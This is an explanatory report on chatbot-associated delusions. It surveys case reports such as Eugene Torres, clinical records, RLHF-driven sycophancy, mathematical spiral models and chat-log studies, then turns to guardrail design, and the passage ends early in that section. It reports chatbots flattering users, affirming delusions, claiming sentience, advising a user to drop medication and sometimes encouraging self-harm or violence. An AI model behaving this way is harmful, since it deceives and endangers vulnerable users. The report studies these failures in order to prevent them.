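# Building guardrails into AGI to protect users from harmful beliefs

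## What are these guardrails, and what are they meant to prevent?

Guardrails are measures built into an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep its behaviour within set limits. Familiar ones stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons. Newer ones are meant to prevent false beliefs that harm users or others, which some people develop after talking with chatbots at great length. These people become convinced that they have a cosmic mission, that the software is a god or a captive mind, or that their family is against them. Psychiatrists and technology writers want developers to build this protection into their systems. The proposal is more urgent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, because more people would trust and consult it.

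Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). Within weeks he believed that he was "trapped in a false universe" and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) adds details from the New York Times. Torres had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot reportedly called him one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It encouraged him to stop taking his medication and promised that he could fly if he totally believed it. He spent up to 16 hours a day in these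 conversations before he realised that something was wrong and stepped back.

### The machinery in plain terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this training, the model will continue any sort of text and makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, to shape how it behaves towards users. Much of this relies on human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred.

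The method makes models' answers helpful and readable. But as Chandra and colleagues note, users often give good marks to answers they find agreeable, so the method also rewards models for pleasing people. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model will praise a weak business plan, and it can just as easily find merit in a user's theory that they are a soul planted in a false world.

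The model bases its replies on its context, which consists of the earlier conversation and any stored memory it uses. It cannot independently observe the user's life. If someone has stopped sleeping, the context won't show it unless they mention it or the times of their messages reveal it. After weeks of talk about Breakers, most of the context is about Breakers, so a reply that fits the conversation will tend to fit the story too.

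Developers can add guardrails at several points. They can change post-training so that the model agrees less readily, give the model standing instructions, or add a classifier, a separate program that labels a message or conversation, for example as showing signs of delusion. Many guardrails need a trigger, the condition under which the system changes its behaviour, and all of them need a better behaviour to switch to. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has suggested a guardrail with both parts, which Dolan describes. The system would look for indications of psychosis, such as references to hidden messages or a supernatural identity, and then steer the conversation towards mental health resources instead of affirming the idea. Torres's conversations would presumably have triggered it early, but a novelist's might trigger it too.

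### What people come to believe

Here, a harmful belief is one that a person forms or strengthens in conversation with an AI and that hurts that person or others. People can disagree about which beliefs qualify. The clearest examples are AI-associated delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that grow during extended AI use, whatever their cause. They fall roughly into four kinds by subject.

Torres's belief in a false universe is a belief about the world. Chandra and colleagues also mention Allan Brooks, a user whose conviction that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery was partly a belief about the world too. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how users with such beliefs can feel that they and the chatbot are uncovering a true nature of reality that nobody else knows.

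Some harmful beliefs are about oneself. Torres thought that the universe was false and that he had a special part to play in it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes two more alarming cases. A forensic psychiatrist at University of California Davis Health evaluated about 30 people in one year who faced violent felony charges. Two of them had developed messianic beliefs, and chatbot use had intensified their delusional thinking before the crimes.

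Other users form beliefs about the AI itself. Dolan retells accounts from Rolling Stone of a man who believed ChatGPT was a divine mentor and of people whose spouses thought the software was alive. ChatGPT gave the man titles such as "river walker", and some of the spouses believed they had brought the software to life themselves.

The remaining kind of harmful belief concerns other people. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* recounts a Wall Street Journal story about a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness who, during long conversations with ChatGPT, came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him. ChatGPT's replies appear to have confirmed his suspicions, and the case ended in death.

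Most real cases mix these categories, but the distinctions still help anyone designing a guardrail, because how well the system can judge a claim depends on its category. It can test a mathematical claim, at least in principle. Its developer knows a good deal about what the system is and can train it to describe itself accurately. But when a user writes that his mother is poisoning him, the model has one side of the story and can't hear the other, and some people's relatives really do mean them harm.

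Emotional reliance, meaning attachment to an AI at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, is a separate problem from harmful beliefs, though the two often appear in the same conversations. Someone can neglect every friend for a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is, or feel nothing for it and still believe, with its help, that he has overturned number theory. The two problems occurred together in a case that Aarhus University takes from Rolling Stone, in which a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed that he had reached a sentient being called "Juliet" through ChatGPT, and acted with fatal consequences when he thought the company had taken her away. A guardrail that checked only for false statements would miss the isolated but clear-headed user, and one that counted hours of use would flag many people who are just working.

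### From an editorial to hospital records

Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, raised the possibility of chatbot-fuelled delusions before anyone had a verified case. He had been experimenting with ChatGPT and had what he later called a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He explained why in an August 2023 editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin. A chatbot's replies feel as though they come from a person, but the user knows they come from a machine. He thought this dissonance might feed psychosis in people already disposed to it, especially when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of language models, highlights another part of his hypothesis, that few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard used invented patients as examples, including one who thought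 a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who had devised a plan with it to save the planet.

Many accounts of real cases emerged in 2025, when Østergaard began to receive messages from users, relatives and journalists. Many described very long sessions in which an unusual idea became a firm belief. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The rise coincided with heavy press coverage and an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that critics found overly sycophantic. However, those figures measure attention, and the number of messages could also grow faster than the number of delusions, because people who read about such cases are more likely to recognise one in their own family and write to the psychiatrist who predicted them. That August, Østergaard published an editorial whose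 title described a move "from guesswork to emerging cases", and he called for systematic research.

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases, and that others had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths and several lawsuits. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times for a January 2026 report. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, one psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. In Denmark, Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the group found several cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions.

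Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues wrote the most cited synthesis. Their 2025 preprint examined 17 reported cases, and the version published in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2026 covered 20 media reports. Morrin and a colleague had already noticed patients whose chatbots validated their delusional beliefs, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Morrin described the effect to Scientific American as "a sort of echo chamber for one".

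Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI* reports that review's findings. Chatbots were especially prone to promoting delusions of grandeur. They often answered vulnerable people in mystical language, and some replies purported to channel cosmic beings. Morrin and colleagues concluded that AI might validate or amplify delusional content, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. They left open whether it could produce psychosis in people without that vulnerability. To protect users, they proposed personalised instructions for the chatbot, periodic check-ins that prompt the user to reflect, ways of escalating worrying cases, and digital advance statements, in which people can record while well what should happen if they become ill.

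Twenty press stories are a reasonable place to look for patterns in what chatbots write to people in trouble, but they are a bad sample for anything else. Journalists choose striking cases, families of the dead speak more readily than people who recovered quietly, and nobody writes about the user who proposed a grand theory one night and had forgotten it by morning.

### Why clinicians dispute the term "AI psychosis"

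The press has settled on the name "AI psychosis" for these cases, but many clinicians dislike the term or use it only with caveats. It is not a diagnosis, and psychosis also includes hallucinations and disordered thinking, whereas the chatbot reports mostly describe delusions. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the phrase only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim, although the phrase itself sounds like one, as "alcohol poisoning" does.

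John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who treats psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that news reports had led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. He thinks the label "AI psychosis" now covers any case involving AI, which makes it harder to identify the people for whom a chatbot may really have been the cause. With Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, he proposed asking what part the AI played in each case. An AI acts as a catalyst when it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, and as an amplifier when it worsens symptoms a patient already has. It acts as a co-author when it helps develop a narrative over time that leads towards risky action, as with the teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an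 assassin. It is an object when the delusion is about the AI itself.

What a guardrail could achieve depends on which of these roles the chatbot plays. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and starts to think the chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop even without the chatbot. His other example is a patient who manages an established illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps the patient up at night and away from other people. In that case, changing the chatbot's behaviour might prevent a relapse.

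In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied these roles to clinical records at Vanderbilt. Among 215,712 patients receiving mental health care, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. They classed the AI as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three; one case fitted none of the roles. This is consistent with Torous's belief that the catalyst role is very rare.

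Bergson and colleagues found no cases in which a user and an AI built a delusion together, which is odd, since press accounts describe just that. Morrin considers this the new part of the phenomenon, telling Pharmaceutical Technology that people once had delusions about technology and now have them with it. A likely explanation is that Bergson and colleagues worked from clinicians' notes rather than chat transcripts, where joint construction would be visible.

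In their other main result, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Perhaps chatbots do most harm early in an illness, when beliefs are still forming and nobody has yet intervened. But the illness may instead drive the chatbot use, because people in early psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and want someone to listen to a strange new idea in the middle of the night, when a chatbot is still available. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation. They also found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use, so the presence of AI in a delusion is poor evidence that a chatbot caused it.

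Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Those are also the peak years for the onset of psychosis, so some of these young people would have developed it anyway, and their chat histories will now show it. The chair of psychiatry at Michigan compares a possible chatbot trigger to a strong drug or a painful breakup, which can set off psychosis in someone with an underlying vulnerability. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot or the vulnerability was the cause. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but provisional explanation, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a model's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts.

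The cause of Torres's episode is less clear than it first looks. He had no history of mental illness, but he was taking ketamine and some form of medication, changed his ketamine use during the episode, and spent up to 16 hours a day at a screen. Torous warns that press reports may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that lost sleep and isolation can on their own push a predisposed person into psychosis. But Torres's ketamine use and isolation were partly due to the chatbot's advice, so it would be strange to treat them as alternative explanations that leave the chatbot out.

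Østergaard is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, but says his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. He wants clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts and moods change as they talk with chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* says the study could help the industry create guardrails. The logs would at least show whether the strange idea came first from the user or the model, and what the model did with it.

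Developers can act before anyone knows whether chatbots cause delusions or only amplify them. Even if chatbots only amplify delusions, one that declines to confirm them still does some good. The answer does affect how much good to expect and how much inconvenience to other users is justified.

### Carrying the idea over to AGI

Lance Eliot, who writes about AI for Forbes, argued in columns published in 2025 that people will treat AGI as a supernatural force or an oracle, and that developers should build it to discourage this.

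AGI has no agreed test, and people may agree about everything a system can do yet disagree about whether it is AGI. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, argues that this vagueness is part of the appeal, because nobody can refute an idea that has no precise definition and whose arrival date keeps moving. Heaven also argues that belief in AGI often involves magical thinking and a wish for transcendence. Grand expectations of AGI extend well beyond enthusiasts. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises the last book of the statesman Henry Kissinger, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde, for assuming that AGI can out-think, out-manoeuvre and out-fight human beings. Users will bring expectations to a product called AGI that they don't bring to ordinary software, which gives Eliot's prediction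 some support even before any AGI goes on sale.

His two fears need different treatment, though. The belief that an AI is a supernatural force is false however capable the AI becomes, and a system can tell users plainly what it is. The belief that an AI is an oracle has some basis, because a system that exceeds people across most intellectual tasks will often give better answers than anyone the user could have asked, so consulting it is sensible. Users go wrong when they treat its answers as beyond question, or ask it for things that no amount of intelligence can supply, such as the purpose for which they were born. A guardrail against this has to reduce excessive trust while preserving the trust that is justified.

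Critics reply that people are less gullible than Eliot supposes, and this objection has considerable merit. Torous points out that some patients have long believed the radio or television was speaking to them. No one reasonably concludes from this that broadcasting causes psychosis. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and the documented cases of severe delusion are few by comparison. If the great majority of users will never mistake a computer for a god, constant reminders that it isn't one would burden them needlessly and might lead them to ignore the system's warnings altogether.

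However, people who are not especially gullible may also be at risk. Torres was an accountant looking for help with office work. Chandra and colleagues have built a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can drift into false certainty when the chatbot is sycophantic. Torous doubts the label, but he thinks chatbots differ from television because a psychiatrist can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to him, whereas a chatbot really does reply.

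None of this shows that people in general will worship AGI, and Eliot has little evidence for that claim. The more modest claim that people at risk will use AGI is easier to defend. *Delusions by design?*, the 2025 preprint by Morrin and colleagues, observes that psychiatry has concentrated on purpose-built therapy tools, while people with mental illness will increasingly use general AI systems as a routine part of daily life. An AGI would be the most general of these systems, and people at risk would use it for the same reasons as everyone else, such as help with tax returns and homework.

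## How can talking to an AI lead someone into a harmful belief?

A chatbot can lead someone into a false belief by agreeing with them often enough, if they take its agreement as evidence. This can happen even if the chatbot has no aim of persuading them and tells them nothing false. The tendency to agree comes largely from post-training, and its effects depend on the person as well as the software.

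### Why training on approval produces agreement

To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers first use raters' choices to train a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If the raters lean towards agreeable answers, the reward model learns that preference too, and the adjustment strengthens it.

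*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that before training, a model would agree with a false belief one time in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. If agreeable answers get three times the weight of corrections, the odds become 3 to 4, and the model agrees 43% of the time. If corrections get the higher weight, the same training makes the model more accurate. A model that never agreed before training still never agrees afterwards, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

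So the outcome depends on whether agreeing with the user or correcting them earns more reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement with the false belief scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large pools, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

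The reward favoured the correction on most questions, so this result is less damning than the usual account, in which human feedback simply produces flattery. But it failed to do so on a third of them, which is still a large share. These questions also had known answers that a careful rater could look up, which isn't possible when a stranger claims to have a cosmic mission.

Raters might favour an agreeable answer because it feels kinder, even if they do not share the user's belief, or because they do share it and mark a correction down as a mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when users rate the answers to their own questions. Developers can make a model so agreeable that everyone notices, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update. It rolled the update back in April 2025 because, according to *Do Large Language Models Get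 Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

Developers of more recent models still face the same incentive. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, one to be strongly agreeable, and one given no special instructions. In a test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. The researchers then assigned about 400 people to one of the versions, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the agreeable versions any higher than the unmodified one. A developer who follows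 user ratings therefore has a reason to hold back on correction, but little reason to make the model more flattering than it already is.

### How agreement becomes a loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from how the habits of chatbots and people interact. A flattering reply would do little harm if the user dismissed it, but people prefer information that supports what they already believe, and they reason towards conclusions that comfort them. They also judge how far to trust a speaker partly by how confident the speaker sounds. This works tolerably well with other people but badly with chatbots, which write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong.

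A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user grows surer, and the next message shows it. That message becomes part of the context, so the chatbot fits its next reply to a stronger suspicion, which the user reads as the independent opinion of a well-informed listener. This loop can strengthen the belief even if the user and the chatbot each shift only slightly at every step.

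Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker and another played a chatbot. Each conversation began with the worker wondering whether the team had left them out of lunch on purpose. The researchers gave the workers different degrees of paranoia and the chatbots one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, the more paranoid one party's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. This is weak evidence about people, because no people took part and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It does show how readily the software adapts to a suspicious partner.

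The title of Dohnány and colleagues' paper borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to a close companion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not insane and has no delusion to pass on, so the comparison may be more figurative than accurate. Dohnány and colleagues would largely accept this, since they use "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for the software's role. The loop can still occur if the chatbot believes nothing, because it only requires messages that read as though a believer wrote them.

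Some people are more vulnerable to the loop than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a companion that cannot reject them, and an isolated person has fewer friends to test an odd idea on. But sensible users without these vulnerabilities may also be at risk.

### A rational user who still goes wrong

Chandra and colleagues tested that conclusion by simulating a user without human weaknesses. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she holds her beliefs as probabilities and revises them exactly as far as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She is unsure which of two possible answers to a question is true. In their example, the question is whether vaccines are safe, which is the truth in the model, or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps.

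1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in seven rounds out of ten.
2. The bot privately samples two facts, such as the day's headlines. As vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, those chances would be the other way round.
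3. The bot picks one fact to report. In an impartial reply it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic reply it reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, true or false.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

A fact that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous as in a world where they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such fact the user hears therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, and each fact that points to safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at 50%, or odds of 1. One confirmation of the false view takes her to 60%, three to 77% and six to 92%. Eleven leave her just short of 99%, and the twelfth takes her to 99.2%, or odds of about 130 to 1. Only the difference between the number of confirmations and contradictions matters, so 30 confirmations and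 18 contradictions have the same effect as 12 confirmations in a row. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as the user reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood, a level at which she might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

An impartial bot hardly ever leads a user into a harmful belief. Three in five facts support the truth, so after 100 rounds the user has moved an average of 20 net steps toward it, and the chance that she ever ends up 12 net steps in the wrong direction is at most (2/3)^12, or under 1%.

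When the bot is sycophantic, its replies depend on what she says. Suppose she has become nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, and says so almost every time. A bot that is sycophantic in 60% of its replies will confirm her view in all of those and, by chance, in 40% of the rest, or 76% of replies in total. If more than one reply in six is sycophantic, confirmations will outnumber contradictions and false certainty will sustain itself. Chandra and colleagues use an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that leading models were sycophantic between 50 and 70% of the time.

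The simulations ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. At every level above zero, even 10%, spirals were more common than with an impartial bot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled into certainty about something false, and the other half became just as certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level, so agreeing with users adds to the harm that false information does.

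### Two remedies tested in the model

Chandra and colleagues tested whether making the bot tell the truth would prevent spirals. They restricted it to real facts, as a developer might by having a chatbot look up and cite its sources, but still let it choose the fact that would please the user. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was significant even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

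A bot that always picks the fact most pleasing to the user can reinforce a false belief using only true facts. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, an impartial bot would report a misleading fact 40% of the time. When the bot has two true facts to choose from, the chance that at least one points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A user who keeps voicing the false view to a bot that picks facts to please her will therefore hear real evidence for it in nearly two rounds out of three. The researchers chose two facts to keep the simulation manageable, but with five the figure would be 92%. A system that knew many more facts could nearly always find a true one that supports the user's view, so being better informed would not necessarily make it safer.

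The other remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, and she estimates how sycophantic this one is while she weighs the evidence. The warning makes spirals less common at every level of sycophancy. But when between 10 and 50% of replies are sycophantic, spirals are still more common than with an impartial bot, because she has good reason to keep listening. Above 50%, the flattery is so blatant that she stops trusting the bot and stays undecided.

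A perfectly rational person can know that a chatbot is flattering her and still be led into a false belief. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge facing a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek. Even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy completely, the prosecutor will still win more convictions than an impartial one would. Transcripts show that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

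Combining a truthful bot with a warned user does not eliminate spirals either. They are still more common than with an impartial bot once 20% of replies are sycophantic. For a warned user, a sycophantic bot that tells the truth is more dangerous than one that lies, probably because a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of bias. In a product with a billion users, even a remaining rate of one in a thousand would affect a million people. Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy itself and treat accuracy and warnings as useful additions.

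Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, use a different model and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They define the strength of the loop as a = a_e × a_f, where a_e is how strongly the assistant echoes the user and a_f is how strongly the user responds to flattery. In the simplest case, where the user has no prior leaning, the user's own scepticism keeps them undecided as long as a is less than 2r, where r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views if left alone. Above that threshold the undecided position becomes unstable, and a slight early lean can grow into either of two entrenched beliefs. Strong, authentic outside evidence can still dislodge a false one. Because the two strengths multiply, reducing either to zero ends the loop. Warnings therefore look very effective, but only because Ghosh and colleagues assume that an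 informed user barely responds to flattery, which is what Chandra and colleagues set out to examine.

### From ideal users to real ones

Chandra and colleagues model the user as an ideal Bayesian, who never gets tired, lonely or frightened. They acknowledge leaving out the excessive hours and social withdrawal common in real cases, and the model also omits lost sleep and strong emotion. These omissions make it too optimistic. It is too pessimistic in another respect, because its user hears only from the bot, whereas most people have a relative or colleague who will tell them when they are talking nonsense.

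The simulated user's starting point is a bigger problem. She begins at 50%, but hardly anybody is evenly divided on whether they are a soul planted in a false universe. A user who began at 1% would need 23 net confirmations to pass 99%, which is not many more than the 12 needed from 50%. But at 1% she would voice the false belief only about once in a hundred rounds, and the bot would agree with her correct belief in the others. The model therefore suits questions on which people are unsure, such as vaccine safety, much better than messianic beliefs. To explain messianic beliefs, it would have to allow for users who play with ideas they do not yet believe, as Torres did when he asked about simulation theory, and for chatbots that volunteer grand claims of their own.

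Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, developed a similar theory and tested it on people. They gave 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a narrower guess such as "increases by two" is tempting. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it and received new numbers. When the numbers came from a prepared random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving as usual, 5.9% did, and the chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

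Agreement cannot be the whole explanation for this striking gap. Only 14.1% of people found the rule with a chatbot instructed to contradict their guesses, which was not significantly better than the 8.4% who found it with one instructed to confirm them. Random examples may just be more informative. The task also took only about five minutes, and people's sense of self did not depend on it.

Opinions people already hold may be harder to shift. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain arranged, which ran to seven exchanges on each topic, the chatbot's manner did not significantly affect how often participants changed their minds. But participants were more likely to become less confident after talking with the accuracy-first version than with the unmodified one. Over a short conversation, then, the main harm of an agreeable chatbot may be that it leaves people more confident than an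 honest one would.

### What the chat logs contain

Delusional conversations last much longer than any of these experiments. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, 391,562 messages in all. The participants came through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. (DelusionEval, a test for chatbots, draws on the same logs.)

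The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what a message might contain. They had a version of Google's Gemini 3 apply the labels, giving it each message along with the three before it, and checked 560 of its decisions by hand. Gemini matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, and the raters agreed only moderately well with each other, so the frequencies below are approximate.

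| What the message contained | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises the user's words back to them | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

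Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Their definition is broad and includes summarising the user's words back to them, which good listeners do and which need not make a reply less accurate. Telling users that their ideas have grand significance is harder to excuse, and the Bayesian model doesn't account for it. Chatbots commonly rephrased what the user had written, extended it, and then added that the idea was unique and had enormous implications, which could lead the user to mistake a hunch for a discovery.

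All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user sent a romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in its next few messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who have long conversations may be more likely to send romantic messages. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

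In the logs, users also expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33%.

Everyone in the sample had reported harm, though, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore cannot use the results to estimate how common such spirals are. Without a comparison group of unharmed users, we also cannot tell whether the chatbots behaved unusually in these conversations. Chatbots might tell unharmed users just as often that a business idea will change the world.

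### Who leads whom

The logs provide some evidence about the order of events. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare an account in which the user drives the delusion and the chatbot merely echoes it with one in which each influences the other. The two-way account fitted the messages far better.

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but half of that effect faded within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and took nearly twice as long to fade. Overall, the chatbot influenced itself the most. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional.

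A chatbot can continue a delusion without sycophancy, the usual explanation, if it is staying consistent with its earlier replies in the context. Developers normally want that consistency. The Bayesian model doesn't include this effect, because its bot responds only to the user's latest statement. Reducing sycophancy might therefore stop a chatbot from taking up a delusion but do less to make it drop one that it has already been writing about for an hour.

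Mehta and colleagues caution that the dependence they found over time does not prove cause. Something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could influence both the user's messages and the AI's, and a long conversation about one strange subject will look persistent whatever keeps it going. The data also come from the same 19 people. A proper experiment would have to lead volunteers into delusions over weeks, which the researchers regard as unethical.

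### Heavy use and reliance

Researchers can ethically ask people to chat with an AI for a few minutes a day and see how they fare. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

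People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and less sociable at the end of the month than lighter users, after accounting for differences at the start. They also scored higher on problematic use and on emotional dependence, a measure close to emotional reliance that covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. If heavy users do see other people less, they lose some of the outside evidence that could break a loop.

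The trial cannot establish that longer chatbot use caused any of this. Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The associations were also small, and participants' loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than their chatbot use did. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but because they all used a chatbot, these changes could have been due to the season.

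Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were unexpectedly associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. People who consult a chatbot for explanations and advice may come to need it without ever thinking of it as a friend, and a guardrail that detects only affection would miss them.

The trial did not measure delusions, and its users were very different from the people in the chat logs. They averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, while Torres spent up to 16 hours a day.

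## Where in an AI system can a guardrail be built?

A developer can try to break the loop between user and chatbot in five places. It can change the model's post-training, intervene in the model's internal calculations, give the model standing instructions, run separate programs that check the conversation, or redesign the product around the model. These guardrails differ in how much of the conversation they can use, what they cost, and how quickly the developer can correct a mistake.

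### Post-training

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process for changing how a model responds to distressed or deluded users. First, the company maps the kinds of harm that could occur. Second, it measures them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Third, it asks outside clinicians to review its definitions and policies. Fourth, it trains the model and changes the product. Finally, it measures again and repeats the work where the results fall short.

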